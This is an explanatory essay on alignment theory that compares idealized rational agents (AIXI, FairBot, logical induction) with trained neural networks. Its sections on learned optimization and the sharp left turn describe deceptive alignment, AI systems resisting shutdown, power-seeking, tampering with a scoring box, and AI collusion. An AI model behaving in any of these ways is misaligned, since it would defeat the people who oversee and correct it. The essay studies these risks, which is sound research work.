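# From idealized rational agents to trained networks as the object of alignment theory

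## Background: idealized agents and trained networks

Alignment theory is the branch of AI safety research that looks for general reasons to expect a powerful AI system to behave as people intend. Researchers have pictured such a system in two ways. The older picture is an idealized agent, a reasoner defined by rules of rationality and often assumed to have unlimited computing power. The theory leaves open how anyone would build it. Agent foundations, the research tradition based on this picture, began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. The newer picture, which has drawn a growing share of the work since 2023, is a trained network, a neural network whose behavior comes from an automatic training process instead of being written line by line by engineers.

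Both groups want theory because testing is not enough. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda, call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they argue that even extensive testing cannot establish this. One of their examples is a search program used to design an oscillator circuit. Its solution used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which would never have happened in a simulation with only the parts that seemed relevant. A system more capable than its makers would have many more such tricks available, and some of the situations that matter most cannot be tested beforehand. The founders of Resolution, a research nonprofit that started in 2026, describe the same need in terms of neural networks. They want principled reasons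 to think that the good behavior they see in training and evaluation will carry over to long, large-scale tasks that nobody can easily control.

### The idealized agent

Economists and decision theorists build an agent out of beliefs and preferences. The beliefs are probabilities: how likely each outcome is if the agent takes a given action. The preferences take the form of a utility function, which assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent likes better. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. For an action A, with the sum running over every outcome o:

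EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

The standard illustration, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the walker puts the chance of rain at 60 percent. Carrying it keeps the walker dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains. The expected utility of carrying it is 5 and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker carries it. If the three utilities change from 5, 10 and 0 to 4, 8 and 2, the order of preference stays the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. Utilities therefore have to represent how strong the preferences are as well as their order.

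An ideal agent updates its beliefs on new evidence by Bayes's rule. It multiplies the old probability of each possible state of the world by the probability of the new observation in that state, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the walker with the second set of utilities sees dark clouds, which appear on 90 percent of rainy days and 30 percent of dry ones. The probability of rain rises from 0.6 to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.12), or about 0.82. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella falls to about 3.1, so the walker takes it after all.

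An agent that acts over a long period also needs a world model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, defines this model as two rules: one for which observations each hidden state produces, and one for how actions change the state. The agent updates its belief about the hidden state after every observation. It chooses a policy, which is a rule that determines its next action from everything it has seen and done so far, by selecting the one with the highest expected utility over complete histories. The definition doesn't involve hardware, code or training, so anything whose choices fit the pattern counts as such an agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences among gambles fit expected utility maximization whenever they meet four consistency conditions.

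The classical picture becomes unrealistic for any real machine at the division step in Bayes's rule, because the agent must divide by a total over every possible state of the world. This is trivial with two states, rain and no rain. But a world with 300 yes-or-no facts that may all depend on one another has 2³⁰⁰ states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Unless the problem has special structure that permits a shortcut, the agent must add up a term for each state, and do it again after the next observation. Choosing the best policy is no easier, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. As Levine notes, the classical picture assumes unlimited computing power.

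Alignment theorists call a solution unbounded if it would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on the Alignment Forum, uses chess as its central example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfect chess by searching the tree of all legal games to the end. The tree is finite, so this solves the problem in principle, but no computer can carry it out. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion.

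AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the counterpart of Shannon's program for agents in general. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. This defines an agent completely, but nobody can run it. Apart from the computing power it would need, AIXI is also idealized in that it is outside the world it models and interacts with that world only through inputs and outputs, whereas a real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on. Soares and Fallenstein made this gap one of the open problems in their agenda.

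### The trained network

A neural network is a function built from layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a list of numbers b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry of the result, which gives σ(Wx + b). The entries of W and b are the network's parameters, or weights, and large models have billions of them. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, and training sets the parameters.

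Training requires a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters.

An example with two parameters shows how this works and what it leaves open. Suppose a network scores the objects in a maze, and the right score is 1 for a door and 0 for anything else. The input x₁ is 1 if the object is a door and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 if the object is red and 0 otherwise. The network has a single layer without b or σ, so it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the training examples, every door is red and nothing else is. The other objects correctly score 0 whatever the parameters are, so only the red doors contribute to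 the loss, which is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

Both parameters start at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2 in each direction. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises both parameters to 0.2, and the loss drops to 0.36. The next step raises them to 0.32, and the loss drops to 0.13. The parameters settle at 0.5 each, where the loss is zero.

The loss is zero at every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Its slope is always the same with respect to w₁ and w₂, so gradient descent always changes both by equal amounts, and the starting point determines where on the line they end up.

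| Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) | Training loss | Score for a blue door | Score for a red object that is not a door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, −0.2) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| (−0.2, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The network in the second row is mostly a door detector, and the one in the third row is mostly a detector of red things. They behave the same on every training example, so their training loss is the same.

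Large networks have far more freedom than this. Levine cites a result of Zhang and colleagues that such networks reach zero training error even on labels that are pure noise, and that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. Noise contains no pattern to generalize from, so a perfect fit does not guarantee good predictions on new inputs. Networks trained on real data usually do predict well on new examples from the same source, so training somehow favors certain fits over others. Singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, offers one account of which fits it favors, based on a quantity called the learning coefficient.

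A network's behavior is harder to predict on inputs that differ in kind from the training examples. It depends on which algorithm the network has learned, and separate training runs can produce different algorithms for the same task. Levine gives the example of networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. They build their answers from some of the group's irreducible representations (roughly, its basic patterns of symmetry), and which ones they use varies with the random starting point.

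### Agents that training finds

Neither detector in the maze example has a goal. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what follows if training produces a network that does have one. Their work, which MIRI supported, is the step between studying idealized agents and studying trained networks. It is concerned with an agent that training produces and whose goal no designer has specified.

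Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings, and so is a planning program. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either. However, a network could come to run its own search if planning helps it do well on the training task. There would then be two optimizers. The training algorithm, or "base optimizer", would work toward the loss or reward that the engineers chose. The network, or "mesa-optimizer" (from a Greek word for "below"), would work toward an objective that nobody wrote down, which training retained because it led to good scores on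 the training examples.

This splits the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers want and the loss or reward they specify. Inner alignment means closing the gap between that specified objective and the one the network's own search optimizes.

The red doors above come from the paper's illustration of an inner alignment failure. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red, and it earns reward for reaching a door. Later it enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It may go to the doors, or it may navigate just as skillfully to the red objects. In the second case, its abilities have carried over to the new setting but its objective has not, which is more dangerous than incompetence. Once training is over, the agent's behavior is guided by its internal objective, and the reward no longer has any influence.

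Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, which selected organisms for spreading their genes and produced humans, who make plans and sometimes decide not to have children. They present this as an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. They worry particularly about "deceptive alignment", in which a network models the training objective well enough to pursue it as a means to some other end, so that good behavior in training would be poor evidence of a good objective.

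The argument is conceptual and conditional. Hubinger and colleagues grant that the conditions under which training produces optimizers are very poorly understood, and that preventing such optimizers might remove the need to solve inner alignment. They also leave open whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a network to have a coherent objective. Even so, the paper changed what a theory of alignment would have to explain. A theory of ideal agents may describe what a learned agent would be like, but whether one appears, and with what objective, depends on training. Because they define an optimizer by its internal structure, observers cannot tell from behavior alone whether a network is one.

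### Chronology

- On 23 December 2014 MIRI released its technical agenda, with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) as the announcement. The agenda came out again in 2017 as a book chapter, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI chose the new title to help distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning systems.
- On 11 June 2019 Hubinger and colleagues completed *Risks from Learned Optimization*.
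- On 22 October 2023 van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Announcing Timaeus*, introduced a new research organization whose first focus was singular learning theory and its use in alignment.
- In January 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research, a change of strategy that dated from 2023. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time. At the end of June 2024 the Agent Foundations team left, and MIRI gave the same pessimism about timing as the reason.
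- In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute launched Resolution, at first under the name Sequent, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported that month.

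## The case for studying idealized agents

MIRI's researchers spent years studying theoretical agents like AIXI, though they never expected anyone to run AIXI itself. Their argument has three premises. First, the systems that matter most will learn, modify themselves and build successors, so the details of today's networks may not last. Second, some facts about agents hold regardless of what the agents are made of. Third, a problem that nobody can solve with unlimited computing power will not become easier when computing power is limited.

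### Successors, generality and unlimited computing

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda under its later title, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) doubt that people will design a superintelligent system directly. They think people will more likely build a generally intelligent system that then rewrites itself or builds something smarter. The safety of the final system would then depend on how well the initial system reasons about its successor. The initial system can't work out what its successor would do in every situation, because a successor that predictable would not be smarter, so it needs general reasons to trust the successor. MIRI calls this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. The premise is still in use. In a 2026 announcement,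 *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen wants theory about how superintelligence will behave after extensive learning and self-modification.

The agenda also covers only problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would face, whether it arrives in ten years or a hundred. Nate Soares made the same claim for software of any architecture in MIRI's 2015 statement of its approach, using probability theory as his analogy. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner, but engineers who know probability theory can work out where a system that handles uncertainty will fail. For example, they can check whether it gives any hypotheses zero prior probability, because it could never learn that those are true. Soares thought AI still lacked pieces of theory just as large.

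To find them, he asked what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal is to fill the universe with diamond. Programmers know how to solve some tasks by brute force on such a machine. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. The machine can treat every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that contradict its observations, and give the answers that the rest predict will score well, all without looking inside any hypothesis. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the machine's best plan is probably to break it open and change the score. To make diamond, the machine would have to look inside its model of the world, find the carbon atoms, and keep finding them after it learns that atoms consist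 of smaller particles, and nobody could write a program that does this on a computer of any size.

Soares compared this with Edgar Allan Poe's 1836 essay, which argued that no machine could play chess because no move necessarily follows from the one before. Someone who believes that is not ready to write a chess program, however fast the computer. Shannon's game tree supplied the missing concept. Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere in physics, because both are unrealistic but necessary for understanding anything more complicated.

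### Two programs that cooperate by proof

The best-known result in this style concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores one point more whatever the other player does, so classical game theory predicts that both defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code. The paper's alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

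When FairBot plays FairBot, both programs cooperate because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is hard to predict because each program's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to predict the outcome without hints in his presence, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

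Proofs can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements about what it proves. Write □φ for the sentence "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

If Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The sentence □φ → φ looks harmless, since it only expresses trust in proofs of φ. But arithmetic can prove it only for sentences that it can prove anyway. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself. Gödel's methods guarantee that some ψ is provably equivalent to "□ψ → φ". Assume that arithmetic proves □φ → φ. It can then reason as follows:

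1. If ψ has a proof, so does the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ.
2. If ψ has a proof, so does □ψ, because checking a proof is mechanical.
3. Together these give a proof of φ, so □ψ → □φ.
4. By the assumption, □φ → φ, so □ψ → φ.
5. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so arithmetic has now proved ψ. It can therefore prove □ψ, and by step 4 it proves φ.

For the two FairBots, let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B "the second cooperates with the first".

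1. □A → B and □B → A. This only describes the two programs, and arithmetic can verify it from their code.
2. So if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates. This result depends on cooperation being the action that requires a proof. If two programs instead cooperated by default and defected only when they found a proof that the other would defect, both would defect, by the same five steps.

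As long as arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. But FairBot misses out on points by cooperating with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

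The original FairBot searches proofs of any length. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that two FairBots that search only proofs of up to k characters also cooperate if k is large enough. According to Levine, it is still an open problem how large k must be, although Duclaux and colleagues have since formalized this kind of cooperation in the proof checker Lean.

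The result is good evidence for the premise about generality. FairBots cooperate even if they were written in different programming languages or, within limits, use different systems of logic, so their cooperation depends on how each program's decision relates to proofs about its opponent. The result also shows that the classical prediction fails for agents that can read each other. Levine considers this a hazard as well as an opportunity, because AI systems could use the same transparency to collude against people. But step 1 of the argument is a provable link between what a program can prove and what it does. FairBot has this link because its programmer wrote it in. A trained network's parameters are also readable, but they come with no such link, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training would produce one.

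### Probabilities for unproved statements

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but most reasoning relies on some grounds for a conclusion without a proof. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner might know exactly which machine is inside and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will fall into. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Bayes's rule doesn't solve the problem either, because if a computable reasoner starts with probabilities for all mathematical statements and updates on each new theorem, those probabilities can keep swinging forever.

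In 2016 Garrabrant and four co-authors proposed a standard called logical induction for such a reasoner. As Levine describes it, the reasoner runs a market. Every mathematical sentence φ is a stock, which can be taken to be worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price ℙₙ(φ), its probability for φ, while a process slowly proves theorems. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy (roughly, one whose computing time grows only moderately with n) can make unlimited profit at limited risk.

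Several guarantees follow, and in each case the reason is a trader who would otherwise get rich:

- Prices settle down. If the price of φ kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever.
- In the limit, the probabilities are consistent. If φ and its negation kept costing 0.9 together, a trader could buy both, and exactly one of them would pay 1.
- The reasoner learns patterns before it has proofs. Suppose a fast program prints a new theorem every day, each with a longer proof than the last. If the day's new theorem kept selling for under 0.9, a trader could buy it each time and wait for the proof. So the prices of new theorems must approach 1 on the day they appear.

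Garrabrant and his co-authors also showed that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion. Theorists learned from this that even a reasoner with limited computing power can have a standard of good belief, if only bets that a trader could find quickly count against it. However, the guarantees apply only in the long run. A reasoner could post foolish prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, whereas a network has to answer immediately. The theory also contains nothing like gradient descent, so it gives no reason to think that a network's probabilities would follow the same pattern.

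### Criticism from inside the tradition

A sharp criticism of AIXI as a model of real agents came from MIRI itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that first appeared in 2018, contrasts two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store even one complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, she can modify herself, and no clean boundary separates her from her surroundings.

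AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei, who are separate from their environment. It considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. The known proofs that AIXI acts well, rather than just predicts well, also assume that the true environment is among those it considers, which an agent smaller than its world cannot count on.

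Knowing its own code can be enough to make an agent choose badly. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and knows its own code. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the 5. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition is true. This argument can be formalized in the agent's logic, which therefore proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, the same theorem that made the FairBots cooperate, it also proves P, so the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10. Demski and Garrabrant add that making the agent slightly uncertain about its own actions often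 does not fix the problem.

The afterword, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), presents such puzzles as signs that the field has the wrong basic concepts of agency, not as predictions that real AI systems will make this mistake. It warns against building powerful systems while those concepts are still wrong. Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it leaves out problems, such as self-reference, that an agent inside its world cannot avoid. They do not object that it is impractical, and they side with theorists who study models that nobody would run in order to understand ones that people would.

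Some later models address part of this. Some use reflective oracles, for instance, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines equipped with the same device, and answer at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. These let agents reason about one another as ordinary parts of the world, but doing so still requires unlimited computing power. Each of these models is therefore idealized in a different way.

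| Model | Computing power | Relation to its world | Knows every consequence of its beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Unlimited | Outside it | Yes |
| Agents with reflective oracles | Unlimited | Inside it, among other agents | Yes |
| FairBot limited to proofs of k characters | Limited | Other programs read its code | No |
| Logical inductor | Finite, but far beyond practical use | Left open; it only sets prices | No |

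*Embedded Agency* also covers learned agents. Its last part discusses searches that produce other optimizers, the subject of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which Garrabrant co-wrote. It also gives an extreme version of the argument against relying on tests, in which a program should print only ones and a single zero would be a catastrophe. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a zero, the longest wait for the first zero grows faster with length than any computable function, so no feasible amount of observation could rule out a late zero in every case. However, this is a worst case over arbitrary programs, and a network trained on particular data is not an arbitrary program.

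### Whether successors make today's networks irrelevant

People close to MIRI did not expect the first powerful systems to resemble MIRI's models. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, a participant guessed that the fastest route to general AI was a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, very unlike a design that put safety first. Soares expected a highly reliable system to need at least some parts built from the ground up for safety. The program therefore depended partly on developers choosing to build such parts.

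A reader of the LessWrong post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that useful safety theory could come before advanced AI. The reader argued that the two would have to develop together and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. MIRI partly came to accept working on existing methods. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the researchers would spend about half their time on a new machine learning agenda.

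The premise about successors also supports a weaker conclusion than its holders wanted. If everything depends on how the initial system reasons about its successor, researchers need to understand the initial system. If that system is a trained network, its reasoning comes from training. A theory of trust between agents would still be useful, but researchers would also need an account of what the initial system had learned.

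### The dispute over coherence theorems

A theorem about utility maximizers applies to a future system only if that system maximizes utility. The usual reason to expect that it will comes from coherence theorems, which show that an agent whose choices or beliefs are inconsistent in certain ways will accept a series of trades that is sure to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for any exchange it prefers. Starting with the apple, it pays for the cherry, then for the banana, then for the apple again, and is three cents poorer. Inconsistent beliefs can cause the same kind of loss. An agent that assigns a probability of 60 percent to rain and 60 percent to no rain will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one worth a dollar if it rains and the other a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets form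 a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and the agent is 20 cents poorer in any weather.

The argument is that a capable system will not waste resources in this way, so systems will behave more like expected utility maximizers as they become more capable. Demski and Garrabrant describe the corresponding argument for Bayes's rule, which is that if an agent updates in any other way, its actions on Monday will conflict at least slightly with its actions on Tuesday.

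One objection is that calling a system a utility maximizer doesn't help predict what it will do unless something restricts what its utility function is about. A machine that does nothing but twitch is a perfect utility maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. The fruit trader is one too if its utility function favors going round in circles.

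The standard theorems also assume that an agent can rank any two options, but an agent with gaps in its ranking can still avoid sure losses. A worker might prefer their current job with a raise to the same job without one, but be unable to rank either against a job in another city. The worker might leave the job with the raise for the one in the other city, then return to the old job at the old pay. The worker can prevent this without filling the gap in the ranking, by refusing any option that is worse than one already given up.

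Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent must know every consequence of its beliefs to be safe from every Dutch book. Every physical agent misses some, so someone who has worked out more of the consequences can exploit it.

The best reply is that real systems will face a particular kind of pressure, because companies want systems that turn money, time and computing power into results, and will replace a system that wastes these with one that doesn't. This restricts the utility function to things that people pay for or that a system can accumulate, so the prediction rules out some behavior again. Logical induction also offers a no-loss standard that a limited reasoner can meet. This reply is reasonable, but it turns a mathematical claim into an empirical one. How consistent a system becomes, and about what, depends on which losses its training and its users penalize. The theorems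 describe what complete pressure would produce, but they don't measure how strong the actual pressure is.

Even a coherent system is not necessarily dangerous. Soares and Fallenstein argue that most goals would put a superintelligent agent at odds with people, because more resources help with nearly every goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines the leading defenses of that claim about resources and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to support the fear that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity.

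### What the premise about unlimited computing needs

Part of this premise is true. Any program that runs on an ordinary computer also runs on one the size of Jupiter, so a problem with no solution on the larger machine has none on the smaller. Soares relied on this when Jacob Cannell suggested, in the comments on MIRI's statement, that more computing power might make the problem harder, because a system would extend its model so far into the future that nobody could define sensible goals over it. Soares answered that one can always leave the extra power unused.

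The argument requires the problem to stay the same when limits on computing power are removed, and another commenter doubted that it does. A system with unlimited computing power can replace all its models with a single one at the level of the smallest particles. Its problem is then what happens to a goal about carbon atoms if the true model has no atoms in it. A limited system never has a single true model. It switches between several, so it has to make sure that "carbon atom" refers to the same thing in each. The commenter thought that ordinary machine learning research would probably solve this different problem. Conversely, *Embedded Agency* describes problems that an agent smaller than its world faces and an unlimited agent outside the world never does. A solution for unlimited agents may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for limited ones. Such a solution is also hard to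 check. *Unbounded analysis* concedes that nobody can run the code and that certain errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

The premise also holds only if "solve" means "understand". Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that evolution produced human brains by brute search, without understanding anything. Cannell argued that machine learning, like computer graphics, is a field of approximations in which people find good methods by intuition and experiment. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same about their hand-written rules, until Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models that made a whole class of those rules obsolete. Cannell answered that graphical models had replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were the first method to replace them almost everywhere.

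In his reply about expert systems, Soares also imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a system build models of the world at many levels. He strongly expected that the programmer would be able to explain the algorithm, but he also mentioned the possibility that the programmer wouldn't know either and had only trained a big neural network for a long time. That possibility is much closer to the situation in 2026. Levine writes that even the engineers who design AI systems can often follow their reasoning only by reading the text that the systems produce as they work. Developers obtained the capability without the theory that Soares thought they would need. His warning about building powerful systems that nobody understands still applies, but now to trained networks.

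## The case for studying trained networks

The usual argument for studying trained networks starts from how little anyone knows about future AI. In the form that some alignment researchers gave it in 2023, it has four premises:

1. Alignment research has to rest on assumptions about future AI systems, because researchers can observe only present ones.
2. Stronger assumptions make the research more tractable, because they let researchers prove or measure more. They also make it less robust, because the results may not apply if an assumption is false.
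3. Future systems will probably be neural networks, however much they differ from today's in other ways.
4. Neural networks share regularities in how they learn, and researchers can find these in the networks they already have.

The conclusion is that alignment theorists should assume that a future system will be a neural network, but assume little else about it. This is a compromise between two more familiar assumptions.

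| Assumption about future systems | What researchers can do with it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| They will resemble the language models of 2023 | Try out alignment techniques directly | More capable systems respond differently to the same techniques |
| They will be neural networks | Look for general laws of how networks learn | People or AI systems build powerful AI in some other way |
| They will be agents that maximize expected utility | Prove theorems about ideal choices | Real systems don't have goals that are consistent enough |

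Assuming that powerful AI will be a trained network may be safer than assuming it will be an idealized rational agent. The assumption about agents has the advantage that it doesn't depend on how anyone builds the system, but the dispute over coherence theorems shows that nobody knows whether or when expected utility will describe real systems. The assumption about networks is also most likely to hold if powerful AI arrives soon, which is when current research matters most. An earlier argument, from 2016, relied on a much weaker assumption, that there was a "more than 10 percent" chance of reaching general AI without fundamentally new ideas. On that argument, this chance was enough to make the case where no new ideas are needed a priority, because researchers could already work on it almost as well as they could once such a system existed.

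The fourth premise has the least support. Researchers in Max Tegmark's group, for example, found evidence that networks learn many small, separate skills, starting with the most useful. If this holds generally, a compact "core" of general intelligence is unlikely to appear suddenly late in training, because a network would have learned anything that useful early. Other researchers dispute the conclusions drawn from findings like this one. The inference also has a gap, because "useful" here means useful for lowering the training loss. A network could learn a skill late because it does little to lower the loss, and that skill could still be very important after training.

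### The sharp left turn

The timing of new abilities matters because of a scenario that Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), calls the sharp left turn. He predicts that an AI system will at some point become very capable in areas far beyond its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that its alignment will not extend to those areas. In his scenario, the jump comes from the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees don't, and it doesn't require the system to rewrite itself.

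He imagines a team that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The team gets them to pursue objectives described in plain English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to stop strip-mining in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly, and the team decides that alignment is easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that stopped the systems from believing that bad situations are unlikely still works, but the training that made them accept shutdown fails.

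Soares expects this difference because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. These lessons have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does, so a system that learns some of them tends to learn the rest. No similar process moves its goals toward the ones people want. Almost any goal also gives a capable system a reason to avoid shutdown, so its new abilities work against its training to accept shutdown. Like Hubinger and colleagues, Soares compares training to evolution, and he adds that humans did not change their goals once they understood what evolution had selected them for.

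If he is right, techniques that people find by trial and error could work at first and then fail when they are most needed. But a commenter on the post identified a weak point in the argument. Accurate thinking and the consistent pursuit of goals may both have a simple structure, yet a system could still become a superhuman scientist long before it pursued goals consistently. The commenter compared this with matter and energy, which are equivalent, although humans learned to produce huge amounts of energy without being able to turn it into human-sized piles of matter. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion but also presents the opposite claim, that alignment generalizes farther than capabilities. It traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how much AI systems will act on their own and how closely people will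 supervise them.

Soares admits that people have already seen most of the advance evidence he expects for his prediction, so skeptics will probably stay skeptical until it is too late. But he says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. This gives people who study networks a chance to persuade him, because whether a network's goals are less stable than its skills is a question about training.

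### From training data to behavior

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from how developers align models in practice. In instruction tuning, developers train a model on examples of tasks done the way they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it toward answers that people prefer. In constitutional AI, they base the training on written principles. Each method changes the data the model learns from. Developers use much the same algorithms to make models more capable, so alignment differs from the rest of training mainly in the choice of data.

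Data affects a network's behavior only indirectly, by shaping the algorithms and representations that form inside it. These determine what the network does with inputs unlike its training examples. Two networks can fit the same data equally well with different algorithms, as the door detector and the detector of red things do. Developers choose the data and test the behavior without understanding the internal structure that connects them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment needs a mathematical theory of how data shapes this structure and how the structure determines behavior in new situations.

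A network's parameters determine its output for every input by definition, but the claim that a much shorter description can predict those outputs needs evidence. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to circuits, groups of connected components that carry out a recognizable task. But they expect many learned programs to be messy mixtures of partial programs and rules of thumb, and they acknowledge that the mathematical connection between circuits and generalization is still unclear.

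They also argue that perfect data might not be enough. Suppose developers wrote thousands of pages of specifications, and only perfectly aligned behavior achieved the lowest possible loss. A shortcut that complied on most of the training inputs could still be much simpler than perfectly aligned behavior. According to singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner with limited data can assign more probability to a simple, less accurate solution than to a complicated, accurate one, so training could end at the shortcut.

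Instrumental convergence is the idea that most goals lead an agent to seek things like resources. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues similarly treat it as both a claim about rational agents and a hypothesis about which patterns large networks reliably learn from data. The hypothesis can be tested on networks even if the claim about rational agents stays unresolved.

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into this account because the model's actions help determine the data it learns from next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe this as a further challenge, and they expect reinforcement learning to have a much larger role in future models.

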